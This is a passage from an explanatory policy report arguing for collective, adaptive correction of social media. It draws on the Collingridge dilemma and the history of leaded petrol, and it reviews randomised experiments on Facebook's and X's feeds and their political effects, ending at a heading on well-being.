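# Correcting a technology after its systemic effects are understood: social media and the case for collective adaptive governance

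## The problem of controlling a technology whose effects appear late

The social control of technology is a society's ability to decide what form a technology takes and how people use it, rather than leaving those decisions only to the firms that make and sell it. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that attempts at such control usually fail and tried to explain why. Later writers named his explanation the Collingridge dilemma. It applies to social media because public debate about the platforms' effects on society became serious only when a large part of humanity was already using them.

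### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are unknown while it is easy to change, and once they are known it is hard to change. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, quotes Collingridge's wording of the first half, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Writers on technology policy often cite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that few of them engage with the argument behind it. This is unfortunate because the dilemma joins two quite different problems.

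Collingridge started from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harm only if they know that the technology causes it or will cause it, and can change the technology so that it stops. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the dilemma as a choice between two ways of failing. People who try to control a technology early face a problem of information, because they have to rely on unreliable predictions of its consequences. If they wait and react to the consequences instead, they face a problem of power, because the technology has become rigid.

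Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how manufacturers built cars and how people used them, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the lead in petrol. British officials of the time did try to look ahead. A Royal Commission of 1905 made 24 proposals, including a 5 mph limit for some heavy lorries and a vehicle tax to pay for better roads (Cunnane, *Royal conclusions*). The commissioners could see speed, dust and bad road surfaces, but not photochemical smog, the haze that forms when sunlight acts on exhaust fumes. In Los Angeles in the 1950s, Arie Haagen-Smit discovered that this smog came from car exhaust (Parson, *Social Control of Technological Risks*), and by then the city had grown up around the car.

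Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that the developers of a new technology sometimes know its likely consequences when nobody else does. A law can require them to disclose what they know, but it can do nothing about consequences that no one has yet imagined.

The power problem has several sources. Collingridge's best-known one is entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on the first, so that changing it means changing them as well. Genus and Stirling point to others that his readers tend to overlook. Competitors may put all their effort into perfecting the same design and stop looking for a different one. Experts with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism. Very large systems, with long lead times and a lot of capital sunk in them, are slow and expensive to alter. Parson stresses the political source, which is that by the time the harm is clear,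 people and firms have come to support the technology and want to keep it as it is.

Lack of information and lack of power are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. Better measurement of a harm does not give anyone the power to stop it, and a powerful regulator with poor information can force everyone to change the wrong thing.

The dilemma does not hold for every technology. Parson points out that industrial countries have managed many environmental and safety risks rather well since the 1970s. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine relies on the same combustion chemistry as older ones, so regulators can understand the harm early. In civil aviation the risks are hard to calculate, but engineers and regulators could still build precaution into the equipment and routines because there are few operators, they are technically competent,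 and hardly anyone campaigns for less safe aircraft. Other rules, such as those for polluting cars, came late but did catch up. Parson counts this as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the assumptions about time, knowledge and power on which the dilemma rests. They note that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters for software because its makers keep rewriting it for as long as people use it.

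Parson lists social media among the hard cases, along with other technologies whose risks depend mostly on how people respond to them. Nobody can observe those responses until people are using the technology. Control is also difficult, because the behaviour a regulator would want to influence is spread over millions of households and involves liberties that people care about.

### Systemic effects and defective products

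A systemic effect is an effect on a whole society or market that arises when many people use a technology at once, and that cannot be detected by studying any single user. Smog is an example. A mechanic who inspected one car in Los Angeles in 1950 would have found nothing wrong with it. The harm came from the number of cars, and it affected both drivers and people who did not drive.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). The United States responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which require rigorous clinical trials of new drugs. The harm was terrible, but its victims were identifiable. Doctors could compare mothers who had taken the drug with mothers who had not, and a woman could avoid the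 harm by not taking the drug.

Comparing drivers with non-drivers in the same city would show little difference in harm from smog, because both groups breathe the same air. A driver who sells the car loses its convenience but still breathes the smog. So a systemic effect can be missed by comparing users with non-users, which is one of the usual ways to detect a harm. Giving up the technology, the usual way to avoid a harm, may not help either.

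One technology can have both kinds of effect. Cars can have faulty brakes and also cause smog. A social media app might harm a particular teenager and also change how pupils across a school spend their evenings, including those who never installed it. Evidence of one kind of effect is not evidence of the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

A course correction is a deliberate change made to a widely used technology because its effects have become known. One example is fitting cars with equipment that cleans their exhaust. A redesign made purely to increase sales does not count, even if it also reduces some harm.

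### How a social media platform works

Facebook launched in 2004. On it and the other large platforms, users post text, pictures and videos, and choose which accounts to follow. The follower graph is the map of who follows whom. The simplest feed would show each user the posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the large platforms sort them, usually by engagement-based ranking. This orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, reply or share. When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from strangers. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the person is to respond to each post in each of these ways. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts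 the post with the highest total at the top.

Suppose a click is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Another post, with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so it ranks higher even though people are half as likely to click on it. Whatever the person does next becomes new data for the model. The score doesn't account for whether the reader was glad to have seen the post unless the company adds a term for that.

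The service is free to users because advertisers pay for it. The platform places advertisements between posts, so the longer people scroll, the more advertisements it can sell. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported $59.4 billion of advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026, about 98% of its $60.8 billion total. Over the year, the number of advertisements it delivered rose by 14% and their average price by 12%. Multiplied together, those increases account for almost all of the 27% growth in advertising revenue. A change to the ranking that made people scroll less would directly reduce the number of advertisements, though it could conceivably recover the lost revenue if it kept users from leaving in later years.

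A social media feed is technically easy to change. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* quotes Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, as saying in autumn 2025 that Facebook's systems were showing twice as many same-day Reels (short videos) as at the start of the year. Meta did not have to recall a product or rebuild a factory to do this. Collingridge associated such ease of change with a technology's early life, but Facebook remains easy to change in this way with billions of users. If it is still hard to correct, the main reasons must lie outside the code, for instance in the revenue that depends on the present design and in the question of who has the authority to order a different one.

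Any correction to social media now would come late, because the technology is already in wide use. DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* (2026) puts the number of social media "user identities" at 5.81 billion at the start of October 2026, equivalent to nearly seven in ten people on Earth. Some people have several accounts, so the number of people is lower. The typical user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media, including video on services such as YouTube. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps alone averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter.

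### Two claims and their rivals

This report tests the thesis that course correction works best when it is collective and adaptive. A correction is collective if it binds everyone at once, and adaptive if it is designed to be revised as evidence arrives. Either part of the thesis could be true without the other. For example, a permanent nationwide ban is collective but not adaptive, while a company that keeps testing and revising its own feed is adaptive but not collective, because its competitors do not have to follow.

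Collective correction is meant to address the power problem. A company that gives up engagement on its own may lose advertising to a rival that does not, and a user who quits alone still lives in the society that the remaining users shape. The correction should also be adaptive because of the information problem. If knowledge arrives late and in pieces, the first version of any rule is likely to be partly wrong.

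People who favour precaution would act before anyone is certain of the harm, because some harms are permanent. Eguiluz and colleagues argue for early regulation of AI on similar grounds, citing aviation as a model. In 1959, the odds that a North American flight would end in a fatal crash were about 1 in 25,000. In recent years, the figure for the United States and the EU has been about 1 in 29 million, and safety rules grew steadily stricter in between. But aircraft technology also advanced over those decades, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rules. Systemic effects are also harder to notice than plane crashes. Eguiluz and colleagues are closer to the adaptive position than the word "precaution" suggests, since they want early rules that leave room for supervised experiment.

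Defenders of free innovation would let developers go ahead and deal with harms once they are visible. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which Eguiluz and colleagues quote in order to oppose it, warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". This view takes account of the information problem, because if nobody can foresee a technology's effects, an early rule is a guess and may prevent benefits without anyone noticing. The history of dirty cars gives this view some support, because cars were cleaned up after their harms became visible, although this took regulation.

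Others would leave correction to users and markets. Someone who dislikes a feed can put the phone away or switch to a competitor, and a company that loses users has a reason to improve. This argument has some merit. According to DataReportal, the typical user visits between six and seven platforms a month, so most people already have an alternative. This approach also doesn't require people to agree on what counts as harmful.

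Calling binding rules the "best" correction compares them with other approaches, so a list of binding rules that succeeded would not prove much. A correction works if it reduces the harmful effect itself, compared with what would have happened without it, and if its expense and side effects are tolerable. A new law or a large fine does not by itself show that a correction worked.

The collective claim would be in doubt if a systemic effect fell, and stayed down, because individual users changed their habits or because one company changed its product while its competitors did not. It would also be in doubt if binding rules did not reduce the effect, for example because people evaded them or moved to services the rules did not cover, while voluntary measures did better on a similar problem.

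The most direct evidence against the adaptive claim would be fixed rules that did as well as revisable ones, or better. Reviews that never change anything would also count against it, as would reviews that only loosen the rules, since lobbyists can influence revisions as much as evidence can. Collingridge wanted technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, but Croy objects that staying correctable costs money when nobody can yet say whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify it. This objection is weaker for a technology that billions of people already use, because some of its mistakes are known and regulators can at least estimate what monitoring would cost. It still has some force, because companies and families plan around rules, and a rule that changes every year may serve them worse than a mediocre rule that stays the same.

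## Late recognition of harm and the example of leaded petrol

For most of the twentieth century, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from "knocking", the rattle caused by fuel igniting too early. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Historians have read many of the letters that companies and officials exchanged about it, so the case shows unusually well why people recognise some harms late and how much of the delay was avoidable.

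### Causes of late recognition

Slow and diffuse harm is hard to notice. If a factory worker dies within a week of handling a chemical, his colleagues will suspect the chemical. But small amounts of lead lower a child's intelligence only slightly, and no parent or doctor can tell that a child who scores 97 on an IQ test would otherwise have scored 102. A small loss still matters a great deal if everyone suffers it. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone lost five points, about 4.8% would score below 70, which is roughly 250,000 more children in every ten million.

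As with smog, there may also be no unexposed group left to compare with. A comparison group that has itself been exposed is arguably worse than none, because it makes the harm look small. If a pollutant lowers the scores of heavily exposed children by five points and those of supposedly unexposed children by four, a study comparing the two groups will find a loss of only one point.

The producer of a technology often holds the data on its effects. It usually runs the first tests and can decide which results to publish. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal research they had not published, and social media researchers still depend on the platforms for many records of what users see.

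If critics bear the burden of proof, a product stays on sale until they prove that it is harmful, so missing evidence benefits the seller. The seller then has little reason to look for harm, and the critics may lack the money or access to do so.

### The warnings of the 1920s

Researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, first ran an engine on petrol containing tetraethyl lead on 9 December 1921, according to Environmental Health News. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, the company's chemist, replied that it had,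 "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

Herbert Needleman did some of the later research and fought the industry over it, so he is not a neutral historian. But the letters he and Gee quote are in public archives.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to test the additive on animals. The agreement required the bureau to submit its drafts for approval before publication to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to make the additive. Even in internal letters, the bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead".

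In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, some after violent hallucinations, and 35 more had severe symptoms. At least six others had died at two other sites. The deaths alarmed the press and public within a week, and New York banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its finding that the public was in no danger. Several leading medical scientists objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

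The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. A month earlier, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted in a speech that if sales continued, "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). His prediction is close to the dilemma that Collingridge described 55 years later.

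At the conference, the two sides disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Several doctors wanted to keep the fuel off the market until someone had shown it was safe. The industry's speakers replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. That would have been a fair test for a fast-acting poison, but it was nearly useless for detecting harm that appears slowly. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

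Ethyl suspended sales while an expert committee investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might produce chronic disease that such a short study would miss, and urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money to keep investigating. The service never did the research. Needleman and Gee write that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

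The committee in effect advised approving the fuel, monitoring the results and then reconsidering, which was adaptive in principle. But no law required anyone to monitor the results or set a date for a review, and the fuel went back on sale anyway.

### Kehoe's controls and Patterson's ice

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, became the main authority on lead. He ran a laboratory that the industry founded, and he later became an officer of General Motors. In effect, he held that leaded petrol should stay on sale until someone demonstrated actual poisoning, by which he meant recognisable illness at high doses.

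Kehoe's early studies compared workers who handled the additive with men who did other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead was natural in the body and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that all the men might have breathed the same fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for unexposed subjects in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead there too, in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta, and again concluded that it was natural. He had repeated his first mistake, because people can absorb lead without working near petrol, for example from glazed pots.

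Hardly anyone challenged Kehoe for decades. In the 1930s the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, even ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous. In *Tetraethyl Lead*, an essay written more than thirty years after the original controversy, Kehoe remarked that only "a few persons" still seemed concerned. In the 1980s, Rosner and Markowitz observed in *A 'Gift of God'?* that most public health experts thought the controversy had begun only in the 1970s.

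Some of this silence came from honest ignorance. Most laboratories could not measure very small amounts of lead until the late 1960s or early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

No living population was free of industrial lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, in effect found one in the past. He had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in rocks, which required keeping stray lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere. He went on to collect tuna from the deep Pacific, ancient mummies and cores of Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated.

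Patterson argued in 1965 that modern people carried far more lead than was natural. Needleman and Gee put the amount at 100 times the natural level in one place and 600 times in another. Even the lower figure refuted Kehoe's argument, because it meant that a level could be typical without being natural. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper at the journal's request, recommended publishing it so that his side could demolish it in public. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

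Patterson's measurements showed how contaminated people were, but not how the contamination affected them. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that he expected harm to increase gradually from slight to severe, with no safe level of exposure, but this was still a well-informed guess.

### The American phase-down

Car makers turned against leaded petrol because it damaged catalytic converters, not to protect children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut other pollutants, and General Motors decided to do so with these devices, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so new cars would need unleaded fuel. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer had a reason to defend the additive.

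Older cars could have gone on burning leaded petrol for many years. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting a rule to reduce the lead in that fuel as well, when they were new and very junior employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Patterson's findings would have been the obvious basis for the rule, but Bridbord and Hanson avoided relying on them. His results were difficult to convert into the effect of a given amount of lead in petrol, and the industry had spent years attacking him, so a successful court challenge might have overturned the whole rule.

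Instead, the agency published seven questions about the health effects of lead and invited any scientist to answer. The replies, together with new studies by government researchers, drew attention to the lead in roadside dirt and household dust, which young children swallow. Still, the secretary of the federal health department wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. An environmental group went to court to force a decision, and in December 1973 the EPA issued the rule, which was intended to cut lead emissions from vehicles to 60–65% below their 1971 level by 1980.

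Ethyl and other companies sued and won in January 1975, but the full appeals court reversed that ruling in March 1976. Needleman and Gee quote its view that, under the Clean Air Act, regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The court in effect moved the burden of proof, as the doctors at the Washington conference had asked fifty years earlier.

Needleman's best-known study came out in 1979, after the rule was in force. He used public money, which had been almost unavailable for such work since 1925. Teeth store lead for years, whereas blood mostly shows recent exposure, so he measured the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and compared it with their intelligence and behaviour. He could compare children with more lead to those with less, so he did not need a lead-free group. The more lead children had in their teeth, the lower their IQ tended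 to be, and the average loss was about five points.

A study like this cannot rule out every other explanation, such as poverty. As late as 1988 a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council would not say that the lead levels in British cities were definitely harmful. But later research supported Needleman. When researchers combined data from seven groups of children, they found that a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) went with a loss of about six IQ points.

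Blood lead levels fell quickly as lead was removed from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, lead used in American petrol fell by about 50%, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. The average for American children was 13.7 µg/dL in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. In the late 1970s, 77.8% of children aged one to five had blood lead levels of at least 10 µg/dL, and by the early 1990s 4.4% did.

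Lead was also disappearing from food cans, plumbing and paint, so removing it from petrol cannot explain the whole decline. But the same pattern appeared in other countries. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found that blood lead fell as lead was removed from petrol in every country it examined. The 1999 review it updated, which covered 17 studies, had found a median correlation of 0.94 between lead in petrol and lead in blood, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

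Blood lead did not follow the lead content of petrol everywhere. In Christchurch, New Zealand, it fell for several years while the lead in petrol stayed the same, so the fall must have had another cause, possibly better laboratory methods. In Mumbai, the lead in each litre of petrol halved between 1985 and 1995, but people burned about twice as much petrol and blood lead hardly changed, as one would expect if blood lead depends on total emissions. Rules that limit the harm per unit of a product may therefore fail to reduce total harm if the number of units grows.

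The phase-down also created the comparison group that researchers had lacked, so some of the best evidence for removing lead from petrol became available only because removal had already begun. Bridbord and Hanson point out that nobody could have identified effects below 10 µg/dL before the phase-down, because virtually every American child had a blood lead level above that. US health authorities lowered their threshold for concern from 60 µg/dL in the 1960s to 10 µg/dL by the early 1990s.

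### How much of the delay was ignorance

Mansfield Clark warned about leaded petrol in 1922, and the American rule on it took effect about 54 years later, in 1976. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1995. In 2002, 117 countries were still using leaded petrol, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's statement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria sold the last of it in July 2021, 99 years after the first warning.

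When the evidence became adequate depends on the standard of proof. The doctors who wanted the fuel withheld in 1925 thought well-founded suspicion was enough, while even Needleman's study might not have met Kehoe's standard. A reasonable middle position is that the evidence became adequate between 1965, when Patterson published, and 1973, when the EPA had the studies of dust. On that view, the evidence was inadequate for 43 to 51 years, and effective action in the United States came only 3 to 11 years after it became adequate.

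Much of the ignorance about the harm from leaded petrol was avoidable. The committee had said in 1926 what research was needed, but neither the government nor the industry arranged for independent scientists to do it. It is impossible to know how much sooner they would have found the harm, because the instruments of the time were poor. Resistance explains more of the later delay. The court case delayed the American rule by over two years, and additive makers fought to keep their other markets. Needleman and Gee report that two former executives of Octel, a British producer, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Aside from this resistance, some poorer countries had to pay to upgrade their refineries.

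Germany and Britain both decided to act in 1971 with access to much the same science, so ignorance cannot explain why Britain moved more slowly. Germany cut the permitted lead content of petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and to 0.15 in 1976, at little cost to its economy. Britain, which had Europe's largest additive plant, planned to reach 0.4 only in 1976 and then postponed that target.

### Whether the pattern is general

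One case proves little about technology in general. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covered 14 hazards and examined when the first credible warning came and what the authorities then did. The first reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. For CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the agency dates the warning to 1974, and governments responded much faster. The agency explains delay by noting that the costs of prevention are visible, immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are vague and come later. The second volume (2013) includes Needleman and Gee's chapter. In another chapter of that volume, *More or less precaution?*, the agency blames vested interests and also scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is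 harmful.

These cases show that the pattern recurs across very different hazards, but not how common it is, because the 2001 volume contained only warnings that turned out to be right. People remember Henderson because leaded petrol was harmful. If it had been harmless, he would have been forgotten as an alarmist, as many others may have been.

The agency took this objection seriously. For the first volume, it invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and interviews with experts. They classed only four as genuine, meaning that a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

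| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at too narrow a risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on irradiated food and a response to a maize disease.

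The count is useful against people who cite long lists of needless regulations, since 28 of the supposed false alarms were real risks. But it does not mean that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged false alarms, and nobody knows how many precautionary measures there have been. Many of the 32 unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms, which could bring the total to as many as 36.

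Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out alarms that do damage without leading to regulation. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated because of a supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but this case does not count because governments kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner admit that some of their classifications are subjective and that other researchers might reach different totals.

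They also suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, but their own cases give mixed support. The US government suspended its swine flu vaccination programme within months, when doctors reported cases of a rare nerve disease among the 40 million people vaccinated. But American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve further uses of irradiation until the 1980s. A mistaken precaution can also last a long time if nobody has to review it.

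## What is known about the effects of social media on society

Social media researchers, like the scientists who studied lead, have no unexposed group for comparison. People who do not use Facebook or Instagram still live among friends, teachers, journalists and politicians who do. Most of the good evidence comes from comparing individuals within the same society, so researchers know a fair amount about small, short-term effects on individual adults and much less about systemic effects.

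### Why an experiment on individuals can miss a systemic effect

A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to a treatment group or a control group, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. In a typical social media experiment, researchers pay some people to quit a platform, or change their feeds, while everyone else carries on as before. This can show what happens to a person who quits alone, but not what would happen if everyone's use changed at once, which a government needs to know when considering a rule for everyone.

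Suppose the people of a town rate their lives at 70 out of 100 when nobody uses a certain platform and at 64 when everybody does. A person who quits while the others stay gives a rating of 65. The total effect of the platform then has two parts:

| | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Individual part: own use, while others use it | 64 − 65 | −1 |
| Part through others: their use, for someone who has quit | 65 − 70 | −5 |
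| Total effect | 64 − 70 | −6 |

An experiment that pays individuals to quit measures only the individual part of the effect, which is a sixth of the total in this example. It can even get the direction of the effect wrong. If people who quit alone missed invitations and rated their lives at 62, the experiment would suggest that the platform made its users two points happier, even though the town would be six points better off without it.

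Those numbers are invented, but researchers have measured direct and indirect effects on voting. During the 2010 US congressional election, an experiment on 61 million Facebook users randomised who saw messages encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages led about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their friends. So about 82% of the effect came through friends, mostly close ones who probably also knew each other offline.

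*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes four ways in which one person's social media use can affect others. Users pass on what they have seen to non-users. Poor mental health may spread from person to person. People who don't use social media may be excluded. Large institutions also adapt to a public that uses it. For example, a newspaper might write angrier headlines because they do well on Facebook, and its print readers would get the same headlines.

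A treatment can also leak into the control group, and the treatment group can still be exposed to the old conditions. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a person whose feed is switched to newest-first still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. When Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tests a new feature, users who have it share videos with users who don't, which makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. As a remedy, *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes dividing users into clusters that interact mostly with one another and randomising whole clusters. Academic studies done with the platforms have nevertheless randomised individuals. Even randomising clusters would miss effects that reach every cluster, such as a newspaper changing its headlines for the whole country.

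None of this shows that the systemic effects are large. The effects that reach people through others' use of social media could be close to zero or beneficial, as when someone who is not on Facebook hears about a job from a friend who is. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* rightly warns that many near-zero results may understate the true effects. But a small result is not evidence of a large hidden effect, which would have to be shown by another method.

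### The experiments around the 2020 US election

The largest experiments on social media's political effects came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US presidential campaign. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. These were much better terms than the Bureau of Mines had when it tested leaded petrol. Still, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous.

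*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular idea that "echo chambers" divide people. For three months, some of the study's 23,377 participants were shown fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, which reduced such posts from 54% to 36% of what they saw. Their attitudes hardly changed. The study could rule out changes of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of its eight main measures, including affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. On an IQ test it is 15 points, so 0.12 standard deviations would be just under two points.

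*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports another experiment, which replaced engagement-based ranking with a newest-first feed, a popular proposal for correcting social media. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Their polarisation did not change detectably. On Facebook, the amount of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. A third experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds and also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

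Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested the most drastic treatment, which was to take people off the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to do so for one week. The longer deactivation had close to zero effect on polarisation, turnout and belief in the legitimacy of the election. People who left Facebook for six weeks took less part in politics, mainly online, and seem to have known less about general news.

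These results agree with one another, but an earlier one fits less well. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller deactivation experiment from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook deactivation study, and about one in 530 ended up in the main sample. More importantly, most participants had been using Facebook for years, and the people around them kept using it. The 2020 experiments are strong evidence that a typical American adult's hostility to the other party does not depend much on the last few weeks of Facebook use, but weak evidence about whether Facebook has changed American politics since 2004. Nyhan and colleagues note that they could not measure cumulative effects over years, and the deactivation study notes that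 removing many users at once might affect what the news media cover.

### Two experiments on X

In a later study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's permission. They built a browser extension that changed each feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile attitude, such as support for partisan violence. If a post expressed at least four, the extension moved it far down the feed for one group of users. A separate experiment added more such posts to users' feeds.

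The experiment followed 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, but the extension rearranged their feeds only on the last seven. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the recent rise in American polarisation. The estimate of the warming effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

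This experiment may have succeeded where the 2020 ones did not because it targeted hostile posts, whereas much of what Nyhan and colleagues removed was ordinary content from people with similar politics, such as family photographs. Rearranging the feeds had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X. If a larger study confirmed this, a platform could make this correction without losing much advertising revenue. But a loss too small for this experiment to detect could still be a lot of money for a large company.

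Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. About half of each group therefore had to switch.

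Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

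Gauthier and colleagues did not directly test whether turning the algorithm off undoes the effect of turning it on, because they did not switch it on and then off again for the same people. Users who had actively chosen a chronological feed may react differently from users who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference in response, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the group that tested switching off was about three times as large as the other, so an equally large shift in the opposite direction would have been easy to see.

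There is also some evidence of how the effect could last. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If they turned the algorithm off, they would still see posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

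If years of engagement-based ranking have helped to shape which accounts people follow, social media will be harder to correct than leaded petrol in one respect. Americans' blood lead fell soon after lead began to disappear from petrol. A rule that let people switch off the ranking would still leave them following the accounts it had helped to select. That lasting influence would also help explain why the 2020 experiment with a newest-first feed found no detectable change in people's political attitudes.

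### Well-being and the arrival of Facebook at colleges

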